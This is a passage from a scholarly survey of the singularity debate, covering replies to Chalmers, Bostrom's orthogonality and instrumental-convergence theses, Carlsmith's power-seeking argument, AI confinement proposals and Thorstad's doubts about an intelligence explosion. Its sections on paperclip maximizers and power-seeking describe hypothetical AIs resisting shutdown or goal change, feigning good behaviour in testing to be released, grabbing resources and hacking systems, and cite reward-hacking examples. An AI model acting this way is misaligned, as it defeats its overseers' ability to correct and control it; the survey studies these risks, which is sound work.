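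McDermott (2012), an AI researcher at Yale, makes the most direct attack on the later premises in *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers*. He objects that if each machine improves on the last by an exponentially smaller amount, the series approaches a limit. Chalmers replies that this overlooks δ, the minimum size of each step in his argument. His reply answers the charge that the argument is invalid, but it does not show that machines will keep making steps of that size, and Chalmers agrees that one can question this.

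McDermott also says that no method of building AI is extendible without limit. Chalmers thinks this objection doesn't apply to his argument, because he uses extendible methods only to get from human-level AI to AI+, which takes a small extension. After that, he expects more intelligent machines to find new methods. But Awret says that McDermott argues against the extendibility of programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, and doubts that hardware will keep improving, since breakthroughs are unpredictable. If so, some of McDermott's objections do apply to the step from human-level AI to AI+.

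The doubt about hardware matters because Chalmers's fallback argument depends on speed. Even if AI+ is close to the best that clever design can achieve, he says, hundreds of AI+ systems running very fast could come close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a team of the same size and ability would have to run 158 million times faster than people, which takes a little over 27 doublings of speed. Chalmers says that McDermott's reasons do little to rule out such a system, but anyone who doubts that hardware will keep improving has little reason to expect one.

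Chalmers and Awret also differ in their reports of the AI researcher Igor Aleksander's article. According to Chalmers, Aleksander says that existing AI is a long way from human level, and that designing anything more intelligent than people would require complete knowledge of ourselves. Chalmers replies that emulation could work without much theoretical understanding, and that learning and artificial evolution could produce minds quite unlike ours. Awret adds that, for Aleksander, more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design. Aleksander therefore seems to have at least touched on the proportionality thesis, although Chalmers complains that nobody focused on it.

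According to Awret, Hanson accepts all three premises but thinks economic and historical trends are better grounds for expecting human-level AI than Good's argument. He would also measure intelligence by what groups achieve together. Hanson objects that Chalmers's conclusion is too weak to matter, because intelligence is growing anyway. Average IQ scores rise by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture keeps developing. Chalmers replies that this rate would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might get people to the level of AI+ but not to superintelligence. Hanson also notes that human communities made a gain comparable to the gap between mice and people over the past 100,000 years, but Chalmers sees no argument for expecting another gain of that size within centuries. Chalmers's reply works if Hanson is relying on those trends alone, though it also shows how much the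 interest of Chalmers's conclusion depends on its dates.

Two commentators think Chalmers was too cautious. The physicist Frank Tipler argues that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. He thinks the universe must eventually collapse, and that only artificial intelligence could survive long enough to steer the collapse in the way physics requires. Chalmers doesn't claim the expertise to judge the physics, but points out that human intelligence might be enough to steer the collapse. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2012), in *Philosophers & futurists, catch up*, says that progress towards self-improving AI is much further along than many philosophers realize. His favoured design is the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite itself. Chalmers responds that its implementation lags far behind its theory, and that some caution is sensible when AI researchers praise their own designs.

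### Prinz and Dennett

Jesse Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), says that Chalmers's argument proves "both too much and too little". If the reasoning were right, Prinz says, the singularity would already have happened and we would be doomed. He bases this on Bostrom's simulation argument. If superintelligent beings are likely to exist, they could run so many simulated minds that these would far outnumber the rest, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would have reason to destroy us before we built a superintelligence that could threaten them. Prinz adds that disease, weapons or environmental damage might destroy us first.

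Chalmers has some sympathy for the simulation argument, but he doubts that our creators are watching. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of simulations at once and collect the statistics at the end, much as scientists leave programs running overnight. He also expects them to have ways of containing any danger. Both Chalmers and Prinz are guessing about how superintelligent beings behave. More importantly, Chalmers's formal conclusion allows for defeaters, so it predicts very little about what will actually happen. Destruction by our creators would count as a defeater, so the conclusion would stand even if Prinz were right about our doom.

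Daniel Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, praises the article's clarity and fairness and treats it as "a mystery story of sorts" about consciousness. Dennett thinks that anyone who accepts Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one by one should also give up the idea that consciousness is a further fact, beyond what the physical processes explain. He offers seven possible reasons why Chalmers doesn't, including faith, fame and Freud.

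Chalmers answers that his argument shows only that a brain and its working copy are alike, so if the brain's processes leave consciousness unexplained, the copy's do too. He calls Dennett's psychoanalysis of him hopeless, because many people inside and outside philosophy, including Kurzweil, share Chalmers's view.

Dennett says little about the intelligence explosion. Chalmers finds only one concrete objection in his commentary, that any measure of intelligence people devise will favour human abilities and so distort what it measures. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least track something people care about, and an explosion in that would be important enough. Dennett also thinks our dependence on the internet is a more urgent subject, and McDermott thinks the same of environmental catastrophe and nuclear war. Chalmers points out that a topic can be important even if others are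 more important.

Dennett was still as critical in 2015, when his short essay *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* compared the idea to a story with some scientific plausibility and a frightening punchline. By then he was using "singularity" more loosely, for the moment when AI overtakes its creators and seizes power. He and Chalmers later debated the subject in a public conversation, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, in which Chalmers said that all the human minds that have ever existed fill only a tiny corner of the space of possible minds.

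### Controlling the machines

Ben Goertzel, Hanson and Roman Yampolskiy wrote mainly about how to get through a singularity safely. Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposes an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would watch for attempts to build anything more powerful and stop them until people understood the risks. Chalmers doubts it would arrive in time, because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time it was ready, somebody would probably have built a more intelligent ordinary AI. He thinks only enormous worldwide coordination might prevent this.

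Hanson compares the conflict between people and machines to the conflict between old and young, which societies manage with laws and contracts. People could pay the machines to remain loyal, as older generations pay younger ones. Chalmers replies that people may have too little to offer, and that much more powerful machines may have no reason to respect human law. He cites past encounters between invading and indigenous societies. Contracts might work if the machines' values were close enough to ours, but getting those values right is the original problem.

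Yampolskiy, another AI researcher, studies how to confine an AI and traces the problem to 1973 work on computer security. He would never release a confined AI, even if people had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers disagrees, because sooner or later somebody will build an unconfined AI+, and he would prefer the first one to be benign.

### Who took part, and what they wrote about

The 26 articles had 28 authors. Going by the professions Chalmers gives, nine were academic philosophers, eight were AI researchers and eleven worked in other fields, including an economist, a physicist and two writers. Awret describes a few of them differently, for instance calling Plotnitsky a philosopher as well as a cultural theorist, but philosophers would still not be a majority.

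The table assigns each article to one main topic, following Chalmers's descriptions. The last column gives the number of articles with at least one academic philosopher among their authors.

| Main topic | Articles | With a philosopher |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whether there will be AI or a singularity | 12 | 3 |
| How to manage a singularity safely | 3 | 0 |
| What a singularity would be like | 3 | 0 |
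| Consciousness | 3 | 2 |
| Personal identity | 3 | 2 |
| Links with science fiction or theology | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 8 |

Three articles are mainly about how to avoid danger to humanity, and none of them is by a philosopher. A looser definition of articles about that danger would add Prinz's, for a total of four. Six articles are mainly about consciousness or identity. Uploading has no row because it comes up under several topics. In the first issue, the philosopher Barry Dainton's article on simulations and identity runs to 44 pages, as many as the articles by Goertzel, Hanson and Yampolskiy combined, according to Imprint Academic's contents list.

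Dainton and the other philosophers often pursued older questions in a new setting, and their disputes about uploading would be much the same if uploads were no more intelligent than we are. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that anyone survives uploading, partly because, they argue, a person can't get from one place to another without passing through the space between. Chalmers replies that a university can move by decree and a database can move between computers. Dainton thinks a person would survive gradual uploading, because the stream of consciousness would continue, but would not survive having their brain destroyed and then copied.

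The tally is weak evidence about philosophers in general, because the organisers invited many of the contributors, the journal is about consciousness, and Chalmers says that managing a singularity and its consequences was the topic his article covered least. But it shows that someone can be sympathetic to the idea of a singularity without worrying much about extinction. Chalmers classed fifteen articles as favourable or at least sympathetic to a singularity and ten as sceptical, leaving one unclassified. Three AI researchers and Tipler wrote the four articles that called a singularity likely. Five of the nine philosophers were in the sympathetic group, and only Bringsjord was an outright sceptic.

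### The other collection

Eden, Moor and colleagues edited the other large academic collection of the time, *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Springer published in print in April 2013. One of the editors, the philosopher Eric Steinhart, had also written for the journal. In a 2010 announcement on the Singularity Hypotheses website, the editors quoted Chalmers's complaint about academic neglect and hoped their book would help change this.

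The book contains twenty peer-reviewed essays in four parts, three on superintelligence in machines or enhanced humans and one on scepticism. Most essays come with a short critical reply from another writer. Kurzweil, for example, answers Theodore Modis in the part on scepticism. The journal's contributors had all responded to one article, whose author then replied, but the book's essays have no common target. Reviews on the Singularity Hypotheses website suggest that this was a weakness. David Wood, who chaired London Futurists, admired the book but found the writers often "speaking right past each other". The sociologist Ted Goertzel complained that many of the sceptics attacked Kurzweil's popular work rather than the more careful arguments in the same volume.

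Part of the trouble was that the commentators used "singularity" to mean different things. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski observed that some contributors meant an explosive growth of superhuman AI, while others meant people turning themselves into cyborgs. Eric Chaisson of Harvard used the word even more loosely, for any great transition in the history of the universe, and argued that the coming one would be no more significant than many before it.

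## The case that superintelligent AI would be dangerous by default

Few of the philosophers who answered Chalmers in 2012 wrote about danger to humanity. Bostrom (2012) discussed that danger in *The Superintelligent Will*, which set out two theses about the goals of intelligent machines. He made these theses central to his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. In it he argues that disaster is a plausible default outcome, one we should expect unless the machine's makers take special and difficult steps to avoid it.

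The argument has three steps. The first superintelligence could become powerful enough to shape the future as it liked. Its goals need not resemble ours. And almost any goal would give it reason to take resources that people need and to stop people from interfering.

### How one machine could get so far ahead

*Artificial Intelligence*, a review article for philosophers by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, summarizes how Bostrom's book explains the speed of AI progress with two quantities. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI systems, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the systems are to improve. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise and recalcitrance to stay level or fall, partly because developers can always buy more hardware. After a point he calls the crossover, AI systems supply most of the effort themselves, and every gain in capability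 brings a proportional gain in the effort behind the next one. Capability then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant.

The rate of growth matters because it determines how much advantage a small head start gives. Suppose two projects improve equally fast and one is six months ahead. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. In the second case the leader might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Vold and Harris 2021, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*). Bostrom compares humans in a world with a superintelligence to gorillas, whose survival now depends more on people than on anything gorillas do.

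### Why its goals need not be ours

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent it was. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book, says that he never seems to define the term there. The commentary takes it to mean a goal that everything else the agent does is meant to serve.

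Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The thesis is easy to believe on this definition. A route planner, for example, finds the quickest way to a bank equally well for a customer and a robber. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

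Chalmers left open the Kantian possibility that a fully rational machine would also be moral. Bostrom's definition of intelligence lets him avoid the question. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but Bostrom needs to claim only that the man could be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be very good at achieving its goals. The orthogonality thesis also doesn't require Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate, since a strong enough desire could override any motive that came from a belief. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a defence of the thesis, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word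 than "intelligence".

The thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal, whether arbitrary or friendly to humans. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect every superintelligence people actually build to be harmless.

### What almost any goal would require

The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that several things, if attained, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with pioneering work on the idea in 2008.

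Bostrom lists five such means. An agent can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has reason to preserve itself. It also has reason to keep its present goal, because if the goal changes, there may be nobody left working towards the old one. Bostrom considers keeping the goal more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself and may not care which copy lasts. The other three means are better thinking, better technology and more resources.

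None of these reasons applies to every agent. An agent might change its own goals to win trust, for instance by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting others verify the change. An agent with reliable advisers may not need much intelligence. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

He argues in more detail that even a machine with a modest goal would have reason to keep acquiring resources. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still some small chance that it has miscounted or that one is defective. It can keep checking, and gather more resources to do so. Each check is worth less than the last, but if checking has no downside for the machine and no other action would serve its goal better, it never has a reason to stop.

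This example assumes a machine that maximizes the expected achievement of its goal. Bostrom's most extreme conclusion, that a superintelligence would colonize as much of the universe as it could reach, also assumes that the superintelligence has no serious rivals. He says that the possibility of rivals complicates a machine's reasons in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend".

### The paperclip maximizer

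The best-known example in the debate is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth's resources, including those that people need to live, into paperclips.

According to the orthogonality thesis, the machine could know exactly what people value and still want only paperclips. This answers the objection that anything so intelligent would realize that paperclips are not worth destroying a planet for. Instrumental convergence explains why the machine would not just run a factory with the steel it was given. More metal, energy and computing power would all let it make more paperclips, and human bodies are made of usable matter. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off or giving it another goal, since either would reduce the number of paperclips. It would succeed because of its decisive advantage, without which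 somebody could stop it.

Good behaviour would not prove that such a machine was safe. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people because that gets it more digits. If it comes to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it will turn on us at once. Bostrom adds that a machine could foresee this and behave well during testing to get released, which he calls a treacherous turn.

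### Why good goals are hard to give

The paperclip example does not show that anyone would build a machine with such a goal. To show that superintelligent AI would be dangerous by default, and not just possibly dangerous, Bostrom also has to claim that it is hard to give a machine harmless goals. He wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. This is less obviously true of a machine that learns from human examples, because nobody writes down a simple goal for it.

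Vold and Harris give other reasons to expect trouble. People disagree about values, tend to leave things out when they list them, and misstate what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold without considering that this would include his food. In an example Vold and Harris borrow from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a machine asked to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Even a machine with a perfect copy of our present values could be a problem, because it would prevent moral progress if it enforced them permanently.

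Machines that learn by trial and error can also acquire the wrong goals, and Bales and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In the first, developers reward the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. In the second, the system learns a goal that matches the right one only during training. Developers trained another system to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and it learned to collect shields for protection. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. Vold and Harris doubt whether such failures are evidence about much more intelligent systems, which might make fewer such mistakes or more dangerous ones.

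### Restating the case without an explosion

Bostrom's book relies on fast improvement, a single machine far ahead of everyone else, and superintelligence in nearly every field. Later philosophers have tried to make the case without some or all of these assumptions.

Vold and Harris reconstruct the traditional argument with four premises: it is possible to build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage over all other intelligence, people may be unable to control such a system, its intelligence is logically independent of its goals, and AI systems are likely to converge on subgoals that conflict with human interests. The conclusion is that people could build an AI that threatens their existence.

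They use "decisive strategic advantage" more loosely than Bostrom, to mean performance well above human level in the fields that matter. Their argument therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since people might improve the machine themselves. It doesn't require general superintelligence either, because a narrower system with control over stock markets or military decisions might be dangerous enough. But their conclusion is also weaker than Bostrom's. They conclude that such a machine is possible, and they consider the risk very low.

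Vold and Harris also discuss how ordinary human goals could lead to catastrophe, even without a machine that has bad goals. Competing teams might skip safety work, especially if it can only be done on a nearly finished system and pausing to do it would mean losing the race. A government that feared that AI could locate its nuclear submarines might be tempted to strike first, even if no such AI existed. Terrorists or hostile states could use AI to make weapons. If extinction followed in any of these cases, Vold and Harris think AI would be an indirect cause.

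The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the danger from AI in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) adopts this definition. Carlsmith also lists Ord among the writers who argue that AI could be dangerous by pointing to our dominance over other species, as Bostrom does with gorillas. That comparison doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or a single powerful agent, since humans became dominant gradually and in groups. Carlsmith finds it suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will decide much of how they build AI.

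Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, offers a more detailed argument. He is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what they could do with power over people and the world. He argues that by 2070:

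1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and damaging ways, together causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of harm.
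5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

His version of instrumental convergence is narrower than Bostrom's. It says that if a system plans strategically in pursuit of a goal its makers didn't intend, we should expect it by default to seek power in unintended ways too, at least in some circumstances. Misbehaviour alone is not enough to endanger humanity. For example, an AI in charge of an electrical grid may kill people by wrongly sending all the power to one town during a storm. The danger to humanity grows if the system also hacks into other computers to plan its deliveries or resists attempts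 to remove it.

Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might produce planners that never consider seizing power, though he suspects it is hard to stop a good planner from noticing something so useful. He cites as early evidence an OpenAI experiment in which AIs playing hide-and-seek learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for hiding or finding. He notes that the environment was very simple and that nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

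Carlsmith relies less than earlier writers on very rapid progress, self-improvement or one dominant actor, and he tries to avoid treating machines as maximizers of a single quantity. He doesn't rule out any of these possibilities. His fifth premise counts the combined power of all misaligned systems, so his argument doesn't require any single system to take over the world.

Bales and colleagues treat power-seeking and the singularity, which the older argument combined, as separate problems, though the singularity could make power-seeking worse. An intelligence explosion might produce a dangerous system, or a power-seeking system might start an explosion by improving itself. But AI could also gain power because many cheap copies work together, or because people give it control of systems such as military drones. Bales and colleagues keep Bostrom's two theses and the assumption that the machines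 will have goals, but consider all three unsettled.

Dropping the assumption of a single dominant machine makes the argument more realistic, but Bostrom's caveat about rivals then applies. Several powerful systems might hold each other back, or some might side with people. A defender has to explain why the systems' separate attempts to gain power would together cause a permanent loss for humanity. Carlsmith states this claim explicitly as his fifth premise, and a critic can accept the first four and reject it.

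### Why a small probability might be enough

Bales and colleagues say that some theorists think an AI catastrophe is unlikely but would be so bad that it is still worth studying and trying to prevent. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1 per cent chance of killing them all amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough for concern without any special view about the future.

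Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority now, makes a large difference when the probabilities are much smaller. Suppose that a research programme would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only people alive now, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, which is good but may be no better than what the same money could do elsewhere. If humanity would have ten trillion future members unless it went extinct, the programme would save another ten million lives in expectation. *Superintelligence* ends by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, at least "from an impersonal and secular perspective". From an impersonal perspective, everyone who might ever live counts.

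Longtermism also affects how much risk seems acceptable to gain AI's benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the question from a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

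His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everybody at once, launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead, the limit would be 33 per cent.

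Bostrom also uses the model to compare launching now with never launching. When he adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer, the best policy in many cases is to develop the technology quickly and then pause before fully deploying it, often for months or a few years. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the real system to study. He warns that a badly designed pause could become permanent, or push the work towards less scrupulous developers or the military.

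This leaves in place the case that superintelligence is dangerous, since a 97 per cent limit would matter little if the risk were negligible, but it changes whose losses count. On an impersonal view, the loss from a delay of several decades is small compared with the whole future of humanity, and Bostrom notes that he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. According to a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned an impersonal analysis too but left it out for length. In a LessWrong reply to readers of the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct.

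### Whose extinction it would be

The successors that count on an impersonal view might include machines. Bostrom defined existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and a paperclip maximizer would be intelligent and come from Earth. If the maximizer killed every human, Earth-originating intelligent life would not be extinct, but it would have lost its potential for a desirable future.

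Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks who "we" are when philosophers say that AI may kill us all. One answer is animalism, the theory that each of us is a human organism, which implies that no wholly non-biological machine could be one of us. But if "we" means members of *Homo sapiens*, we would also go extinct by evolving into another species, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves says would not in itself be cause for concern. Sauchelli considers extending "we" to biological species suitably related to ours. Even then, if people survived an environmental disaster by gradually replacing everything except their brains with artificial parts, an animalist would have to say that we had gone extinct. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree.

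The main alternative is that we are minds, which persist through continuing memories, intentions and consciousness. If the right kind of mind can run on a computer, an AI system might be one of us. If only such systems survived, humanity might not have ended, particularly if they had tried and failed to save the biological humans. Ord's definition similarly extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that we create. Sauchelli doubts that existing AI systems qualify, because he is not convinced that a non-biological system could have the kind of consciousness that matters for our identity.

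A paperclip maximizer without a mind like ours would not be one of us on either theory. The choice of theory matters more for machines that remember, plan and feel much as people do. Sauchelli points out that transhumanists who hope to live on as uploads cannot define humanity by its biology, because surviving that way would then count as extinction.

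## The case that intelligence will not explode

Bostrom's argument that superintelligence would be dangerous by default relies on machine intelligence growing so fast that one project gets far ahead of the rest. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that we have little reason to expect such growth. He also challenges Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Aleksander and McDermott had already raised the problem of diminishing returns, but Thorstad adds evidence from the economics of research.

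### What Thorstad denies

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will gain general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's future depends on them. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only the predicted growth.

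He points out that even exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years. Most writers on the subject have faster growth in mind. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

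Thorstad thinks the claim that intelligence will explode starts out very improbable and needs correspondingly strong evidence. A period of fast growth is not enough, because fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model extended the trend to project an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect population to level off.

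People disagree about how improbable the hypothesis is at the outset. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reports in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* that 53 per cent of the machine-learning researchers in a 2023 survey thought an intelligence explosion at least 50 per cent likely. But the survey question was about technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years, a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks.

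### Why he expects growth to slow

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish get caught first, and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry increased its research on them about eighteenfold. Thorstad doesn't think AI researchers would escape this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

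He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Building chip factories, mining materials and generating power all take time, and one slow step can hold up the others. Chips also face physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and packing more of them together takes more energy than a circuit can safely carry.

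Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-millionfold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

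This evidence is weaker than it looks, because whether growth is linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in a computer's rating is an exponential rise in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes his measures to propose a plausible one that grows exponentially, and says nobody has. At least one candidate now exists, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks. Whether task length measures intelligence is debatable, but its growth is not linear.

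### A simple growth equation

The dispute is easier to follow with an equation. Let I be the intelligence of the best machines, and suppose that they do all the work of improving themselves:

dI/dt = kI<sup>r</sup>

The left side is the rate at which intelligence grows. The constant k sets the initial pace, and the exponent r determines how much further improvement speeds up as intelligence increases. If I starts at 1, there are three cases.

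If r is below 1, the solution is I = (1 + (1 − r)kt)<sup>1/(1−r)</sup>, and intelligence keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. If r equals 1, the solution is I = e<sup>kt</sup>, which is ordinary exponential growth. Intelligence explodes in finite time only if r is above 1. The solution is then I = (1 − (r − 1)kt)<sup>−1/(r−1)</sup>, which becomes infinite at t = 1/((r − 1)k), when the quantity in brackets falls to zero.

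The table shows how many years each case takes if intelligence initially grows by 10 per cent a year (k = 0.1).

| r | To double | To grow 100-fold | To grow 1,000-fold | To become infinite |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 180 | 612 | never |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 58 | 100 | never |
| 1 | 6.9 | 46 | 69 | never |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 37 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 9.99 | 10 |

Intelligence explodes with an exponent of 1.1 but never with 0.9, although the two are hard to tell apart for the first few decades. With an exponent of 0.9, machines would take 58 years to reach Chalmers's hundredfold mark for superintelligence, which is within the decades he allowed. Chalmers could therefore be right that there will be superintelligence even if Thorstad is right that there will be no explosion. If intelligence began by growing at 100 per cent a year, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large,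 and even an exponent of 0.5 would bring a hundredfold gain in 18 years.

The equation leaves out most of what Thorstad worries about. It keeps r constant, whereas a bottleneck would make r fall as the machines improved. It has no physical ceiling, so it must stop being true before it reaches an infinite value. It omits human researchers, the supply of chips and data, the time experiments take, and the possibility that people decide to stop. It also represents intelligence as one number, but the choice of scale matters less here than it did for chess, because a finite-time explosion remains under any change of scale unless the new scale has a maximum.

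### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's example of Turing and the computer is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were all still available, so it can't show that gains will stay proportionate over many generations. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer. It isn't obvious, either, that Chalmers was right to call the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person small.

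In Bostrom's model, the rate of progress is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. If optimization power rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is constant, the rate of progress is proportional to I, so r = 1. Bostrom's explosive model requires recalcitrance to fall in proportion to 1/I, which makes the rate proportional to I², so r = 2.

Thorstad is not convinced by any of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. He grants that engineers may well improve the first brain emulation quickly, give a machine a whole library to learn from, or run it on better hardware, but he sees no sign that any of these gains would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that one clever piece of software might be all that is missing, or that machines might suddenly become general enough reasoners to improve themselves. Thorstad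 says these suggestions restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

Bostrom's remaining argument appeals to history. He supposes that machine capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says broadly matches Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since research on chips rose eighteenfold, and that intelligence did not double along with the hardware. He concludes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, has been rising.

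For hardware, the effort needed for each doubling has risen, but the effort needed for each unit of improvement, which is how Thorstad defines recalcitrance, has fallen. Chips doubled in capacity about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, a two-millionfold increase, while the effort rose eighteenfold, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Correcting Bostrom's assumption of constant effort lowers r from 2 to about 1.8, which still implies explosive growth.

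Thorstad's objection therefore depends on the other correction. On those same figures, intelligence would explode if every 32-fold improvement in chips more than doubled the machines' ability to do research, but not if exponential growth in hardware brought only linear growth in that ability, as Thorstad's performance figures suggest. So the argument is mostly about how research ability grows with computing power, which we can't learn from the history of chips.

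### More researchers for harder problems

Thorstad's fishing argument is about what a fixed amount of research produces. People who expect an explosion mostly accept that good ideas get harder to find. They reply that the amount of research would not be fixed, because improving AI systems also increases the number and quality of researchers.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes this case at length. Its 22 authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They expect that once AI systems can do expert research at today's running costs, one company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ.

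To find out whether this would be enough, economists estimate the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done on it doubles. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so if returns are above 1, each doubling in efficiency comes faster than the last. (This number is not the same as r in the growth equation, but the threshold is 1 for both.) Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If AI systems did all the research, returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

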